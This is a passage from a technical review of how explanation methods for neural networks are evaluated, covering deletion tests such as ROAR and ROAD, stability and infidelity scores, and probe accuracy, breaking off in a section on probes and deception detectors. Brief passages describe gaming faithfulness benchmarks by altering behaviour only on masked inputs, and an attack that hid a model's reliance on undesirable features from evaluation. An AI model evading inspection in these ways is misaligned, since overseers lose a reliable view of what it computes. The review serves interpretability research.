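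They addressed this by retraining before every measurement, a procedure they named ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each explanation method, they computed an importance map for every training and test image and replaced the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels ranked most important. They then trained five new networks at each level and measured their accuracy. A sharper fall in accuracy means a better method. They included a random ranking and an edge detector as null controls.

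On ImageNet and two collections of bird and food photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking at every level, though all three had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad's averaging didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

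Hooker and colleagues also ran a positive control. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had deleted all 12 uninformative features.

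The formula used to generate the data allows another reading of this result. Every feature also contained a share of one common noise signal, so a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model did depend on those 12 features, so deleting them hurt its performance. A retrained model can do without them because the four informative features contain the noise in different proportions, and the model can cancel it using those four alone. On this reading, the ranking that ROAR rejected failed to identify the informative features but was at least partly right about which features the original model used.

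The same difficulty arises with any retrained network, because it is no longer the one the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues conceded this but argued that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels had informed the original network. That seems right for large drops, but the absence of a drop is much harder to interpret. Suppose a network relies entirely on the word "superb" in reviews that also contain "delightful". If we delete "superb" and retrain, the new network learns to use "delightful", its accuracy holds, and a correct explanation fails the test. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, warn that retraining may mislead when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes more generally that ROAR provides more evidence about which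 features matter in the data set than about which ones matter to a particular model.

Liu and colleagues suggest using artificial data to avoid the problem. If researchers know the exact distribution of the data, they can replace a deleted feature with values drawn from its distribution given the remaining features. The altered input is then plausible, and the original network can process it without retraining. For real photographs or prose, nobody knows the distribution exactly, so the replacement can only be approximate.

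### What the shape of a mask gives away

Retraining also creates an opportunity for the new network to cheat. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* warned that the retrained model (2019) can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue to the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how large the effect can be. Let C be the label, M the mask that marks which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image. The mutual information I(x′; C) is the amount that the altered image reveals about the label, and it limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. It breaks down as

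I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The information that the altered image x′ carries about the class C is I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′), where M is the mask. ROAR should measure only the first term, which is the information the remaining pixels add to the mask. The second term is the information in the mask's shape alone, and the third is what the mask would still add to the altered image. If the removed pixels are filled with a colour that appears nowhere else in the image, the mask can be recovered from x′, so the third term is zero and the information in the mask's shape counts in full.

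Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a network must report whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Suppose the two sides are equally common, the background gives no clue to the side, and an explanation correctly picks out the object. Deleting the object leaves a hole where it was. The three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the altered image still contains the full bit needed to identify the side. A retrained network can reach perfect accuracy by locating the hole, which gives the explanation the worst possible result even though it is correct.

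Rong and colleagues proposed a method called ROAD ("remove and debias"), which replaces each deleted pixel with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels to make the mask hard to detect. With this filling, different versions of the test ranked explanation methods more consistently. Retraining also made little difference to the results, so they dropped it and cut computation by up to 99 per cent. They acknowledge that the mask can't always be prevented from leaking information about the label, because if the mask and the remaining pixels both depend on the label, they must share some information.

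Filling deleted pixels from their surroundings nearly restores them when a map highlights isolated pixels, because their neighbours are usually similar, but it loses the detail in the middle when the map highlights a solid region. Retrained networks can also exploit neighbouring pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. The experiments in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) fit this finding. The method introduced there did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, but about as well as the others once the researchers smoothed its maps.

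Smoothing adds no information about the network, although it might make a noisy map more accurate by averaging out errors. The bias may also have affected the original ROAR results, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. According to *Making Sense of Dependence*, two other tests have different biases, with the deletion score favouring maps that pick out small regions sharply and insertion favouring more spread-out maps. A researcher could therefore change which method scores best by changing the test, without learning anything new about the network.

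### Training the network to accept gaps

Another approach is to train the network on inputs with some features removed, as well as on complete inputs, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar when the test uses them. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) propose this method, called Counterfactual Training, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that a model's reaction to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random seed, which sets its starting weights, and on its prior, meaning the tendencies it has before it learns from data. An explanation based on such inputs then partly reflects the seed and the prior, whereas its users expect it to describe what the model learned.

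In the bird example, ordinary training never determines the weight on artificial edges, so two networks that agree on every photograph could weight those edges quite differently. If the training set also contained masked photographs with their correct labels, a heavy penalty on edges would cause errors, and training would reduce the penalty. The deletion test would then be more likely to rank the beak first.

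Unlike ROAR, this approach lets researchers explain and test the same network. But it helps only people who control the training. Anyone who adapts an existing network this way is explaining the adapted version, which may rely on different features from the original. Hase, Xie and Bansal also say they can't guarantee that their training removes all influence of the seed and the prior.

### Reliability tests borrowed from psychology

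Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) had no correct saliency maps against which to check the metrics' validity, so in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* they tested reliability, using statistics that psychologists apply to tests and raters. A valid metric has to be reliable, so an unreliable one can be rejected without knowing the correct map.

They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and computed maps for 10,000 test images with four explanation methods and an edge detector. They scored the maps by the average drop in confidence over L deletion steps,

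(1/(L+1)) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, and averaged the result over the images. They deleted up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant. When the least relevant pixels go first, a small drop is good. Another metric replaced pixels one at a time and correlated each change in output with the importance that the map had assigned. They tried replacing pixels with the average colour and with random colours.

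To see whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

Here D is the amount of disagreement, so α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. The highest value for the one-pixel metric was at most 0.18.

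These low values may come from errors in the metric, but they may also reflect real differences between images. One method may be more faithful on frogs and another on trucks, in which case a good metric should rank them differently. Tomsett and colleagues say that their analogy between images and raters is imperfect and that they can't separate the metric's errors from real variation among maps. But the low values show that a method's average score is a poor predictor of whether it will produce the better map for the next image.

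The disagreement between metrics is harder to explain away. The one-pixel metric's correlation with the most-relevant-first score ranged from 0.00 to 0.34 depending on the explanation method, and its correlation with the least-relevant-first score was slightly negative for every method. Deleting the least relevant pixels first, instead of the most relevant, also reversed the order of the explanation methods. Gradient × input went from among the best to last, while the edge detector and a method with similar maps did best.

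Tomsett and colleagues partly explain the edge detector's success. The detector gives low importance to areas of uniform colour, such as sky, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that helps to identify the object. It can therefore score well without any information from the network. The team tested only one network on one data set and presented their findings as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not as an estimate of how often they are.

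### Telling real explanations from random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, asked how often a metric scores a real explanation above a random one. They began with cases where metrics contradicted each other. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency ranked LIME's explanation last of four, while a metric that counts how many words must be deleted before the predicted label changes ranked it first.

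Their measure is diagnosticity, the probability that a metric prefers explanation u to explanation v, given that u is more faithful:

D(F) = P(F prefers u | u is more faithful than v)

They took u from LIME, one of two gradient-based methods, or a method that omits one word at a time, and made v by giving every word a random importance. They compared 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text data sets and two kinds of model. The averages for the language model BERT were as follows.

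| Metric | Prefers the real explanation |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.69% |
| Sufficiency | 73.60% |
| Correlation of importance with probability as words are added | 73.34% |
| Share of words to delete before the label changes | 67.62% |
| Correlation of importance with probability as words are removed | 66.91% |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.07% |

The last figure is low because deleting one word rarely changes the label, so the metric usually gives both explanations the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only five model runs per explanation, compared with an average of 87 for the two correlation metrics.

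This null control is useful but easy to pass, yet even the best metric ranked random importance scores above real explanations in nearly a quarter of cases. Chan and colleagues also assume that the real explanations are nearly always more faithful than the random ones. Hooker and colleagues' results for images give some reason to doubt that. If the assumption is wrong, some of the apparent errors may be correct rankings of poor explanations.

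High diagnosticity doesn't rule out the effect of damaged inputs either. Chan and colleagues suggest that comprehensiveness does especially well on BERT because removing important words alters the whole context and is likely to change the output greatly. An explanation could therefore beat random highlighting by finding the words whose absence disrupts the model most, even if the model's decision on the intact text depended on other words. Their comparison can't separate faithfulness from disruption, because a random explanation is neither faithful nor especially disruptive.

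### Raising the score without changing the explanation

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia et al., 2023) reports a sharper test. Changing only how models treat text with words deleted raised their comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, while their explanations on ordinary inputs stayed the same.

Suppose a model gives its label a probability of 0.95 for a complete review, 0.80 without the highlighted words and 0.70 for those words alone. Its comprehensiveness is 0.15 and its sufficiency is 0.25. Texts with words missing are usually easy to tell from complete ones, so an engineer could add a rule that outputs 0.50 when the highlighted words are missing and 0.95 when they appear alone. Comprehensiveness would rise to 0.45 and sufficiency would improve to 0, even though the model's outputs for complete reviews would not change.

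If faithfulness concerns how the model handles ordinary text, it hasn't changed, so a valid measure of it shouldn't change either. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the two scores than a disagreement between metrics would be, since either metric might then be right. The same problem can arise unintentionally. Two honestly trained models may handle fragments differently, and their scores would then differ even if their explanations were equally faithful.

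### Deleting concepts

Some explanations assign importance to concepts instead of pixels. A concept is a direction in the network's activations that researchers try to match to something recognisable, such as a car tyre. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) lists six deletion scores from earlier work on such explanations. Some alter the pixels that belong to a concept, and others set activations or weights to zero.

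Kumar and Ahuja reject all six. They argue that there is no clear way to delete one concept without affecting others, and that zeroing an activation can put the network in a state that no real image produces. They also cite an attack that changed a model's behaviour only on unnatural inputs and so hid its reliance on undesirable features. Their case against deletion rests on such earlier findings, since they didn't apply their own test to the deletion scores.

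That test compares three measures that don't delete anything. Each uses a surrogate, a calculation that approximates the network's output from the explanation. ICE-Eval uses the concepts to rebuild the activations and passes them through the network's own last layer. C-SHAP-Eval trains a small extra network, with about a million parameters, to rebuild the activations. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds up the results.

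They applied all three to explanations of the last layer of a ResNet-50 that classified everyday objects. As a positive control, they built a perfect explanation by copying the layer's weights. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally did the same to the concepts. The table gives the error in the predicted probabilities, averaged over ten runs, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

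| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE-Eval | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE-Eval can't detect random importances because its calculation never uses them. The completely random explanation scored best on C-SHAP-Eval, probably because the extra network had learned to compensate for it. SURF behaved as a valid measure should, but the positive control favours it because the perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF assumes, so the error of zero follows from the algebra. SURF's response to random importances is more informative. With random importances, the surrogate still chose the same top label as the network 97.5 per cent of the time, so a measure based only on the top label would have missed most of the error.

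Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven existing concept-finding methods on the same object-recognition task. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, had the smallest error, 0.195. In one case, they could compare SURF's ranking with a published deletion result. The paper that introduced HU-MCD had used deletion to argue that HU-MCD was more faithful than its predecessor, MCD. SURF also ranked HU-MCD higher when both methods used few concepts, but it ranked MCD higher when they used more. SURF works only for the last layer, where the network's output is a weighted sum of activations, so it can't yet replace deletion scores for explanations of earlier layers.

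## Stability scores and the model's own robustness

Stability scores measure how much an explanation changes when the input is altered so slightly that a person might not notice, whereas deletion tests damage the input heavily. They rely on one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when its decisions are similar. If that holds, a large change in the explanation must come from the explanation method. The assumption often fails because many networks aren't robust, meaning that small changes to the input can have large effects on what they compute.

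Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, made instability a common worry. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels. For all three explanation methods tested, on average fewer than 300 of the 1,000 most important pixels in a map stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberately chosen changes had larger effects. One moved the highlighting from a truck to the cloud above it, while the network still labelled the picture a trailer truck. A doctor who used such a map to decide where to take a biopsy could choose the wrong place.

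### Two measures of stability

Let Φ(x) be the explanation for an input x, written as a list of importances, and let ‖v‖ be the length of a vector v. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz score, which is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

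They argued that an explanation valid at a point should stay roughly constant nearby, and that people may want to use it to predict what the model will do with similar inputs. In one of their examples, a network gave probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 to a photograph of a bull mastiff and an almost identical copy, yet the two gradient maps looked very different.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the division and called the result max-sensitivity:

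SENS(x) = max ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

Low values are good on both measures. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump between two neighbouring points, which may make L(x) infinite. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the importances do, and it is easier to estimate. Yeh and colleagues scaled each explanation to length 1 and took the largest change over 50 random points near the input. This search can only underestimate the true maximum, so an attacker may find a point where the explanation changes more than the score suggests.

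### A correct explanation with a bad score

An explanation that highlights the centre of every image, whatever the network does, scores a perfect 0 on both measures, so stability scores fail this null control. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they never use max-sensitivity alone.

The opposite error is less obvious. For example, a fire alarm with two smoke sensors might output the higher of the two readings, f(a, b) = max(a, b). This function has a kink where a = b, because a different sensor determines the output on each side.

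| Readings (a, b) | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | (1, 0) |
| (1.00, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) |

The gradient is right both times. In the first row, a slight change in a changes the output and a slight change in b does not, and in the second row the reverse is true. But the two explanations differ by √2, or about 1.41, so max-sensitivity at the first point is 1.41 for r = 0.1, the worst possible score for explanations of length 1 without negative importances. The local Lipschitz score is 1.41/0.02, or about 71, for this pair of points, and reaches 200 for neighbours just across the kink. It would reach 2,000 if b started at 0.999 instead of 0.99.

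An alarm that instead outputs the average of the two readings has a gradient of (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, so the same explanation method gets a perfect score. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which proposes a newer set of reliability scores, uses a linear model of this kind as its example of perfect stability. The gradient describes both alarms correctly, and the difference in score comes entirely from the alarms.

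Ghorbani and colleagues made the same point about their own results. They wrote that the gradient map correctly measured the network's sensitivity at the input both before and after the change, so the maps differed because the network was fragile. Many later papers nevertheless treated instability as a defect of explanation methods. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the errors it identifies in the field. Researchers usually check that the predicted label stays the same, but Ju and colleagues point out that this is a very weak check on the model's reasoning. With two labels, even a model that reasoned at random would predict the same label half the time.

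### How much of the score belongs to the model

Mathematical results tie the stability of explanations to the smoothness of the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz score of SmoothGrad is at most G/(2σ), where G is the size of the model's largest gradient and σ is the amount of noise used in the averaging. If training halves G, the bound halves too, even though the explanation method is the same. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) derives similar guarantees, also dependent on the model's smoothness, for several other methods.

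Yeh and colleagues measured the max-sensitivity of gradient maps on two digit classifiers. It was 2.32 on an ordinary classifier and 0.21 on one that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to cause mistakes. The paper elsewhere reports 0.56 for the same method on an ordinary digit classifier, so its settings must have varied, but even that figure is more than twice 0.21. A developer could therefore improve an explanation method's stability score simply by testing it on a more robust network.

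The same dependence appears in language models. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) explained predictions by leaving out one word at a time, and measured how far the five most important words stayed the same when the text changed slightly. The overlap was about 0.6 for two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, and between 0.85 and 0.89 for four larger Qwen and Llama models. LIME, another explanation method, was even less stable on BERT, and the paper concludes that the instability lies in the model. That is plausible, though each method could be unstable for different reasons.

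Stability also depends on the explanation method, not only on the model. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, tested stability under further training rather than altered inputs. They measured how much the regions highlighted for three chest X-ray classifiers overlapped before and after the training, using only the 2,430 images that all three had classified correctly both times. With the LayerCAM mapping method, InceptionV3 was the most stable network, at 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 led by 0.690 to 0.643. A manufacturer could therefore make its network look more stable by choosing which method to report, and Elangovan and Ting want regulators to require that submissions name the method.

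Even if robust networks get better stability scores, they may not be easier to explain. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) tested this by measuring faithfulness instead, comparing an ordinary image classifier, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian one, which represents uncertainty about its weights. The test repeatedly adds a scaled-down copy of the explanation to the image, and a steeper fall in accuracy counts as a better explanation. Across four data sets and six explanation methods, the paper found no general advantage for the robust networks, although the Bayesian one did better with plain gradients.

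This is some evidence that stability and faithfulness can diverge, but the new test has a similar weakness. Adding a gradient map to an image is close to how attackers construct inputs that fool a network. A robust network resists such inputs, so its accuracy may fall slowly even when the explanation is correct. Nielsen and colleagues express each result relative to the effect of random noise, which corrects for robustness to noise but not necessarily for robustness to attack. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad scored best, which is unsurprising because the test favors directions in which the network's output changes rapidly.

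### Comparing inputs the model treats alike

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to remove the model's robustness from the score by changing which inputs count as similar. An ordinary stability test may add random noise to an image, and for one of their examples about half of the noisy copies received a different label. They require that the network's raw score for the predicted label, F(x), also stay close:

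|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

To find such inputs, they train a separate image generator for each picture, on about 1,500 copies of it, and penalise the generator when its images change the network's score or label too much. Their metric, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the explanation of the original picture and the explanations of the generated images.

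They then compared well-trained networks with deliberately undertrained ones on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. On the photographs, the well-trained network was 83.9 per cent accurate and the undertrained one 56.9 per cent. Under an ordinary sensitivity score, integrated gradients ranked last on the well-trained network and fourth on the undertrained one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation dropped from third to last. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks in every data set.

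A steady ranking is evidence of reliability, but the fire alarm shows why it doesn't establish validity. The readings (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are very close and give exactly the same output, yet the correct explanation switches from one sensor to the other. OSR would penalize this correct explanation, just as max-sensitivity does, and it still gives a perfect score to an explanation that never changes. The requirement is also loose in practice, because Kiourti and colleagues chose a δ large enough to admit most images that keep their label.

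Another repair is to divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's activations. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes this as one of three relative stability scores; the others divide by the change in the input or in the output. Activations seem the best choice, since a real change in the computation should show up there, but much depends on how one measures the change. If the alarm computes its output as b + ReLU(a − b), the activation of the ReLU unit falls from 0.01 to 0 when b rises from 0.99 to 1.01. This is a change of only 0.01 in absolute terms but 100% in relative terms, so dividing by the absolute change would make the correct explanation look unstable, while dividing by the relative change might not.

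### When smoothing helps

Defenders of stability scores reply that making an explanation more stable can also make it more faithful. Yeh and colleagues support this with a second metric, infidelity. Let I be a change to the input, drawn at random from some chosen distribution. The explanation predicts that subtracting I from the input will lower the output by I·Φ(x), the sum of each feature's change times its importance. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

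INFD(x) = E[(I·Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Infidelity penalises a constant explanation for badly predicting how the model's output changes when the input is perturbed, which max-sensitivity can't do. However, if the perturbation *I* masks large parts of the input, infidelity has the same faults as deletion tests.

The alarm shows how smoothing can improve both scores. Averaging the gradient over readings within 0.2 of (1.00, 0.99) gives about (0.525, 0.475), and doing the same at (1.00, 1.01) gives about (0.475, 0.525). The explanation now changes by 0.07 between the two points, down from 1.41. If the perturbation I raises or lowers one reading by 0.2, the plain gradient has an infidelity of 0.018 and the smoothed version 0.009, because a change of that size often crosses the kink. But if I changes a reading by only 0.005, the plain gradient predicts the output exactly and smoothing makes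 the prediction worse. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, include the distribution of perturbations among the choices that determine what an attribution means, and they propose a checklist for reporting such choices.

Yeh and colleagues prove a general condition. If Φₖ is the smoothed explanation, then

INFD(Φₖ, x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average of INFD(Φ, z) over neighbours z

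C₁ is small when the model's response to I varies little across the neighbourhood compared with the errors of the neighbouring explanations. C₂ is at most 1 and is small when those errors cancel out. Smoothing is guaranteed to help only if the fraction is at most 1, which requires C₁ to be below 1/4. (The paper gives the limit as 1/√2, at which the denominator would be negative.) Even then, the guarantee is only relative to the average infidelity nearby, which may be higher than the original explanation's infidelity at x.

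On handwritten digits, smoothing lowered the max-sensitivity of gradient maps from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On small colour photographs, it lowered infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 and left max-sensitivity at 1.15. When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing neighbourhood further on the digits, max-sensitivity kept falling but infidelity rose again, so the most stable maps were not the most faithful. Kiourti and colleagues found SmoothGrad the second most stable method and the least faithful. Their measure of faithfulness replaces many pixels at once, up to half of them on the digits, which may explain their less favourable verdict.

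Infidelity has had one small positive control. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks on pictures that combined a photograph of a bird or frog with a caption, one to rely on the photograph and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from the explanation maps which half each network used. They were right 88 per cent of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, and between 47 and 53 per cent with the three others, which is about chance. The first explanation had an advantage, though, because its perturbations removed exactly one half of the picture at a time.

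Infidelity is also a poor basis for comparing networks. Adversarial training lowered the infidelity of gradient maps from 2.42 to 0.36, but the metric is in squared units of the output. Even an all-zero explanation gets a lower infidelity on a network whose output varies less.

### When stability is worth certifying

Some instability comes entirely from the explanation method, not the model. LIME chooses its altered copies of the input at random, and *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows that LIME can produce different maps in two runs on the same image, even though the network hasn't changed. Stability in this case is ordinary reliability, and anyone who relies on the explanation has good reason to demand it.

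Stability under changed inputs matters in itself when somebody might tamper with the inputs. A bank that uses explanations to audit its decisions needs to know whether an applicant can manipulate an explanation by altering a few details that leave the decision unchanged. It doesn't matter to the bank whether the weakness lies in the network or in the explanation method, so a score that mixes the two is acceptable if the certificate names both. Gan and colleagues defend against such attacks by taking explanations for many noisy copies of an input and averaging those near the median. They assume that the network itself is robust to the noise, which requires a separate check.

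How stable an explanation should be also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer debugging a network may want the explanation to include unstable influences, such as background noise, because they are part of what the network does. For that engineer, a high stability score could mean that the explanation has hidden the fault. Someone who wants to learn about the disease in an X-ray, and not only about the classifier, may reasonably prefer an explanation that leaves these influences out and is more stable than the model.

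## Probe accuracy and the labels behind deception detectors

Researchers train probes on a network's activations to predict properties such as whether a word is a verb or whether a statement is a lie. They usually score a probe by its accuracy, the share of its predictions that match the labels. People often draw stronger conclusions from accuracy than it supports, and the labels used for deception probes may be wrong.

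### What a probe's accuracy can support

To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through a finished network, whose weights they leave alone, and record the activations at one layer. Let h be the list of activations for one word. A linear probe computes

softmax(Ah + b)

where softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. A more powerful probe has layers of its own between h and the prediction, and some probes read the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of h. Researchers then measure accuracy on examples that they kept out of the training.

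Researchers have taken high probe accuracy, such as correctly labelling the part of speech of 97 per cent of words, as evidence that the activations contain the information, that the network represents it in an accessible form, or that the network uses it. The first claim is the easiest to show. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. It could, for example, identify each word and assign its usual part of speech. The second claim requires that a simple rule be enough to extract the information, and the third requires that the network's output change when the information is removed.

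### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang tested how much a probe can learn by itself. In their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so "dog" might get tag 14 in every sentence. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

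On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes look equally good if judged only by accuracy on the real tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

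Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because the word's identity is easier to access there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control doesn't resemble language, because "love" always gets the same random tag, whereas its real tag depends on the sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48 per cent on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests had suggested the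 opposite. The results conflict because selectivity attributes success on random tags to the probe alone, even though the activations identify the word and the word determines its random tag. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't measure what the network represents.

Later researchers have adapted the control to the rival explanations they want to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The study scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example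 scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other, so they detect more than position.

### Measuring the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to encode the next block, and repeat with larger blocks until they have sent everything. The total is

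L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the i-th probe gives to the correct labels of the next one. A label that the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and one at 0.99 costs about 0.015. A low total means that the probe learned the labels well from few examples.

A probe on ELMo's bottom layer was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7 per cent). But the description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the tags given the representations, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten.

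Whether accuracy is wrong here, as Voita and Titov say, depends on the claim. The bottom layer represents each word without its context, so it fully determines the word's random tag but not whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Accuracy reflects that the random tags are more fully present in this layer than the parts of speech. But the random tags are also much harder to extract, so description length is better evidence about accessibility.

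Description length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov randomised all of ELMo's weights above the bottom layer, part-of-speech accuracy on the next layer fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, while the amount of data needed to send the labels rose from 192 to 294 kilobits.

### Information that the network doesn't need

An accessible property may still play no part in the network's decisions. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in the past and present tense.

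The probe reached 82.2 per cent accuracy on a simple network that adds up its word vectors, where guessing would give 50. It reached 82.4 per cent on the same network trained on an equally large unfiltered sample. Both figures fell to about 61 per cent when the word vectors started out random, so much of the information came from vectors that other researchers had trained earlier. The filter was imperfect, since its automatic tense labels matched those of the probing benchmark only 89 per cent of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided that problem with an artificial task, in which the networks had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the c well above chance, even though the letter was irrelevant to the task.

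Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how the network's behaviour changed. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers until none was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then had the language model BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly.

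| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

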